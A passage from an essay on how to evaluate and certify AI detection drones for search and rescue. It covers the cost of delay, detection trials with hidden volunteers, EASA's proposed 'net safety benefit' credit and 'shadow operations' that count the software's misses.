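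In this example, a year of delay leads to 20 more deaths if rescuers would have used the drone alongside the ground teams, but 10 fewer if they would have used it to close areas. The example favours the ground teams, because in a real search the person may be elsewhere, and closing an area frees people to look there. But it shows that whether the drone is good enough depends on how rescuers use it, even when the detector and its miss rate stay the same.

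The two camps are also partly arguing about different evidence. Industry complains mostly about permission to fly, where the requirements are strict and slow to meet. The evidence needed to avoid wrongly closing a search area is about detection, and no aviation authority asks for it. A detection trial with 120 hidden volunteers could take six days, compared with the 16 months that Congress allowed for finishing one drone rule. Delay is therefore a weak objection to such a trial, though it is a reasonable objection to requiring 30,000 hours of test flying for a drone that will fly over empty moorland.

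EASA intends to limit how critical AI functions can be initially, so that low-risk uses can proceed sooner. In a search, checking something the system has flagged is a low-risk use, while closing an area because the system found nothing carries more risk.

The proposed Issue 03 includes the idea of a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer, its developers could work to an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor. This would correct a real imbalance, because certification has traditionally given no credit for lives saved. But it could create another imbalance for search drones if makers counted the people a drone finds and ignored those who die because it wrongly reported an area empty. A maker that uses rescues to justify weaker evidence about collisions should also have to count those deaths.

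The other idea is "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real work but nobody relies on it. A rescue team could run the detector on every search while volunteers check all the photographs without seeing its flags, then compare its flags with what the volunteers found. This would not slow down finding people, and the team would build up a count of what the software missed. The count would leave out anyone hidden from the camera, so the team would still need trials with people in known places.
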